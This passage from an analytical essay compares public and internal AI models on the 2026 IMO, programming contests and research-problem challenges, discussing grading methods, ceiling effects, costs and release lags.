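
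Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a similar test in much more detail. Cline, which makes a coding agent, gave eight models each problem and told them only to submit their strongest complete solution. Their only tool was for submitting it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The table gives five of the eight results, with the human medians for comparison.

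| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Human median | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 16 | |

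The two top models did well on Problems 3 and 6, on which the median student scored zero. In MathArena's test a year earlier, GPT-5 averaged 16 points on the 2025 paper, at a cost of $54 per run.

Cline's scores are somewhat generous because it ran every model several times and kept the best mark for each problem. This raises scores more than best-of-n selection does, because the person choosing already knows the marks. The prices cover only the best run. Cline also warns that small changes to the prompt, or an extra retry, can shift a score. For example, Kimi K3 got 42 from Das and 35 from Cline. GPT-5.6 Sol's result seems reliable, since several other groups also got 42 from it with different settings.

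The cheapest gold in Cline's title is much less secure. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, got 21 points for three complete proofs and the other nine from partial credit on the remaining problems. Human coordinators are most reluctant to give partial credit, and losing two points would have dropped the model to silver.

Both top models were public in the week after the exams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, calls Fable 5 the company's most capable general-access model, and Anthropic had by then run GPT-5.6 Sol for its own comparisons.

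The same document describes the most careful of the public-model tests. Anthropic had Opus 5 write four independent solutions to each problem, without tools or a scaffold and with a limit of 256,000 tokens. For each problem, a model wrote a marking scheme, which Anthropic checked against published solutions. Three models then judged each of the 24 solutions: Gemini 3.1 Pro and two of Anthropic's own, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. A solution counted as correct only if all three accepted it, and they accepted every one. Human experts also marked the first solution in each problem's packet, a selection Anthropic had fixed in advance, and all six solutions got seven points each.

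Deciding in advance meant nobody could pick the best proof after seeing the marks. The other 18 solutions help show how reliable Opus 5 was. A model that solves such problems in 90 percent of attempts would get 24 out of 24 only 8 percent of the time, so Opus 5 was probably more reliable than that. Anthropic made one small concession, which was to repeat an attempt with less thinking if it ran out of tokens, and one solution needed this. Memorisation can't explain the result, because the model's knowledge ends in May 2026, two months before anyone outside the olympiad saw the problems.

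Opus 5 therefore matched RedNote's result without the tools and scaffold that RedNote used. In 2025, a public model needed an elaborate loop of checking and repair to get anywhere near gold. A year later, training seems to have replaced much of that process, as it did in programming between OpenAI's 2024 scaffold and o3.

Opus 5 was still unreleased when the exams took place. Anthropic released the model and published its score on the same day, eight days after the second exam, so its release lag is zero.

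### How a tie at full marks loses information

In 2025, the experimental systems led the best public model in MathArena's test by about 22 points. In 2026, both earned full marks, so the difference was zero. The lead may still exist, because of the ceiling effect: a test can't be used to rank contestants who all reach its maximum score.

Suppose a public model solves 97 percent of olympiad problems and an internal one solves 99.9 percent. The public model would get full marks on 83 percent (0.97^6) of six-problem papers. With one paper a year, it would take about six years on average to miss a problem and reveal any difference. The internal model could not score above the maximum of 42, even if it could also prove theorems that have defeated mathematicians for decades.

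The public models Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 42 on the olympiad, but that tie does not predict how they compare on other tests. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model must work out, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 72.7 to 68.8 percent.

OpenAI, for example, probably had a large internal lead despite such a tie. By 1 August, about two weeks after the olympiad, it was using an internal version of its next major model, Astra. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, lists the GPT-6 models, including Astra, under 2 September with 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI may have trained Astra further in August, and the test conditions may have differed, so the lead in July could have been smaller than the 92 points between 7.8 and 99.95.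 It was probably still substantial, but the olympiad could not have revealed it because public models also earned full marks.

An unreleased system with full marks can also be weaker than public models. According to van Weelie, dots studio's own table lists dots3-note Preview at 6.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 75.1 on a test of work in a computer terminal, where Kimi K3 scored 88.3. The olympiad branch may be better than the released model, but presumably not by enough to put RedNote ahead of the leading public models in general. The scaffold probably contributed a lot to the branch's 42 points.

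Vals AI concludes that the IMO may no longer separate the top models. Harder mathematics tests separate them slightly better. MathArena's ArXivMath takes its problems each month from the abstracts of new research papers. On the 49 problems from June 2026, Opus 5 scored 90.8 percent without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol 86.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.0. The gap between the second and third models is clear, but the first two are only about two problems apart, and both are close to full marks on this test too.

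### The programming contests in 2026

The AtCoder heuristic final has no such ceiling, because a better program can always score higher. OpenAI's system came second in 2025 and beat every human finalist in both divisions in 2026, which is clear progress relative to people. But beating humans doesn't show how far the system was ahead of public models. Measuring that lead would require giving a public model the same problem and the same ten hours.

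The Decoder expected OpenAI to try the informatics olympiad next. That contest took place in Tashkent from 9 to 16 August, with 375 participants from 92 countries and territories (Zhong, *IOI 2026*, 2026). After the arguments about secrecy in 2025, IOI's *IC 2026 Feb Minutes* (2026) record a plan to discuss an AI competition run in "a more proper and formal way". Public models' scores on the olympiad's problems still vary widely, at least towards the bottom of Vals AI's ranking, where the 43rd model scores 22 percent and the 47th scores 2 percent. That makes the olympiad a better test than the IMO for weaker models, but OpenAI's 2025 entry had already earned 89 percent of the points, which leaves little room for higher scores.

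No programming contest in 2026 seems to have produced another comparison like the one at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. GPT-5 came within one problem of full marks there, so a repeat with similar problems would probably have ended in a tie.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, in which school pupils solve machine-learning problems, has a separate track for AI models that allows public and internal models to be compared. Under the rules in IOAI (2026), each organisation may enter up to three models, at most one of them internal, and all entries appear on a single leaderboard. A company that entered its best public model and its best internal one would thus reveal the gap between them, at least on those tasks. Companies don't have to enter both. The first entry is free, but a second costs €25,000 unless the company is a sponsor, and the results would reveal a gap that companies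 normally keep private.

### Research problems

Research mathematics offers much harder problems than olympiads, which can be too easy to test the strongest models. Companies have increasingly used unsolved problems to show what their internal models can do, but these tests have no standard conditions and often no marking scheme.

In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, leading mathematicians set ten research problems that they had already solved, some of which had been open for years before that. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted its attempts on 14 February. The company estimated in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five were probably correct.

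The model was still in training when James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, tried it on the problems over a weekend. It solved Problems 9 and 10. As training continued, it solved at least three more, including Problem 6 and, two days later, Problem 4. These results give an unusually direct view of an experimental model improving from day to day, which the annual contests can't provide.

As a measurement of the model, though, the exercise was messy, as OpenAI acknowledged:

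- People sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After experts had commented on some proofs, OpenAI asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them.
- Staff passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT to check and tidy the proofs.
- For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts.

Most of this appears on Tao's list of ways to help a team of students. Such help doesn't make the proofs less correct, but a reader can't tell how many the model would have found alone.

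Checking the proofs was also harder than at an olympiad. OpenAI at first thought its proof of Problem 2 was probably right, then withdrew that judgement after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. IMO graders know the problem well and have seen hundreds of attempts at it, but only a few specialists may be able to judge a research proof, and they may need weeks.

A second batch of ten problems followed in June. The best system solved six or seven, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). This time a public model also had a score. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five, as Scientific American reports. If the two batches were about equally hard, a model that anyone could pay for was by then performing roughly as well as OpenAI's internal model had in February. GPT-5.5 had come out in April, about ten weeks after OpenAI posted its first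 attempts, which would be a much shorter wait than in 2025. This estimate is rough because the problems were different and people had helped the February model.

The June results also show that a lead does not always come from a better model. A system called IMProofBench, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, was built around ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and did better than that model did by itself. When it got stuck, it could consult a "council" of other public models, including Claude and Gemini. If a company had reported the same score for a secret system, many people would have assumed that it came from better training.

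The internal version of Astra produced a stronger result, solving ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that each solution cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. OpenAI also published Lean versions of the proofs, which largely avoids the trouble with First Proof's second problem, although specialists still have to check the formal statements.

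Willison noticed that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If the model solved ten problems out of 12, it can settle most questions of this kind, but if it solved ten out of 500, it succeeds only 2 percent of the time and the attempts cost about $1 million in total. The ten proofs are equally valid in both cases, but a mathematician deciding whether to try the model on their own problem would want to know the success rate.

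Again, there is no comparison with a public model. Since the cost was quoted at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, an obvious test would be to give that model the same problems, the same scaffold and $2,000 per problem. If it solved none of them, Astra's lead would have to come from the model itself. The solutions would not spoil the test if GPT-5.6 Sol had no internet access, because it was released before OpenAI posted them. OpenAI could run the test most easily because it knows exactly what scaffold and instructions Astra had.

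The public did not wait long for Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 on 2 September, about a month after publishing the proofs. In 2025, four or five months passed before either company offered a plausible successor to its olympiad system. The internal version may have had settings that customers don't get, as Google's olympiad system did, in which case the wait for an equivalent system would be longer than a month.
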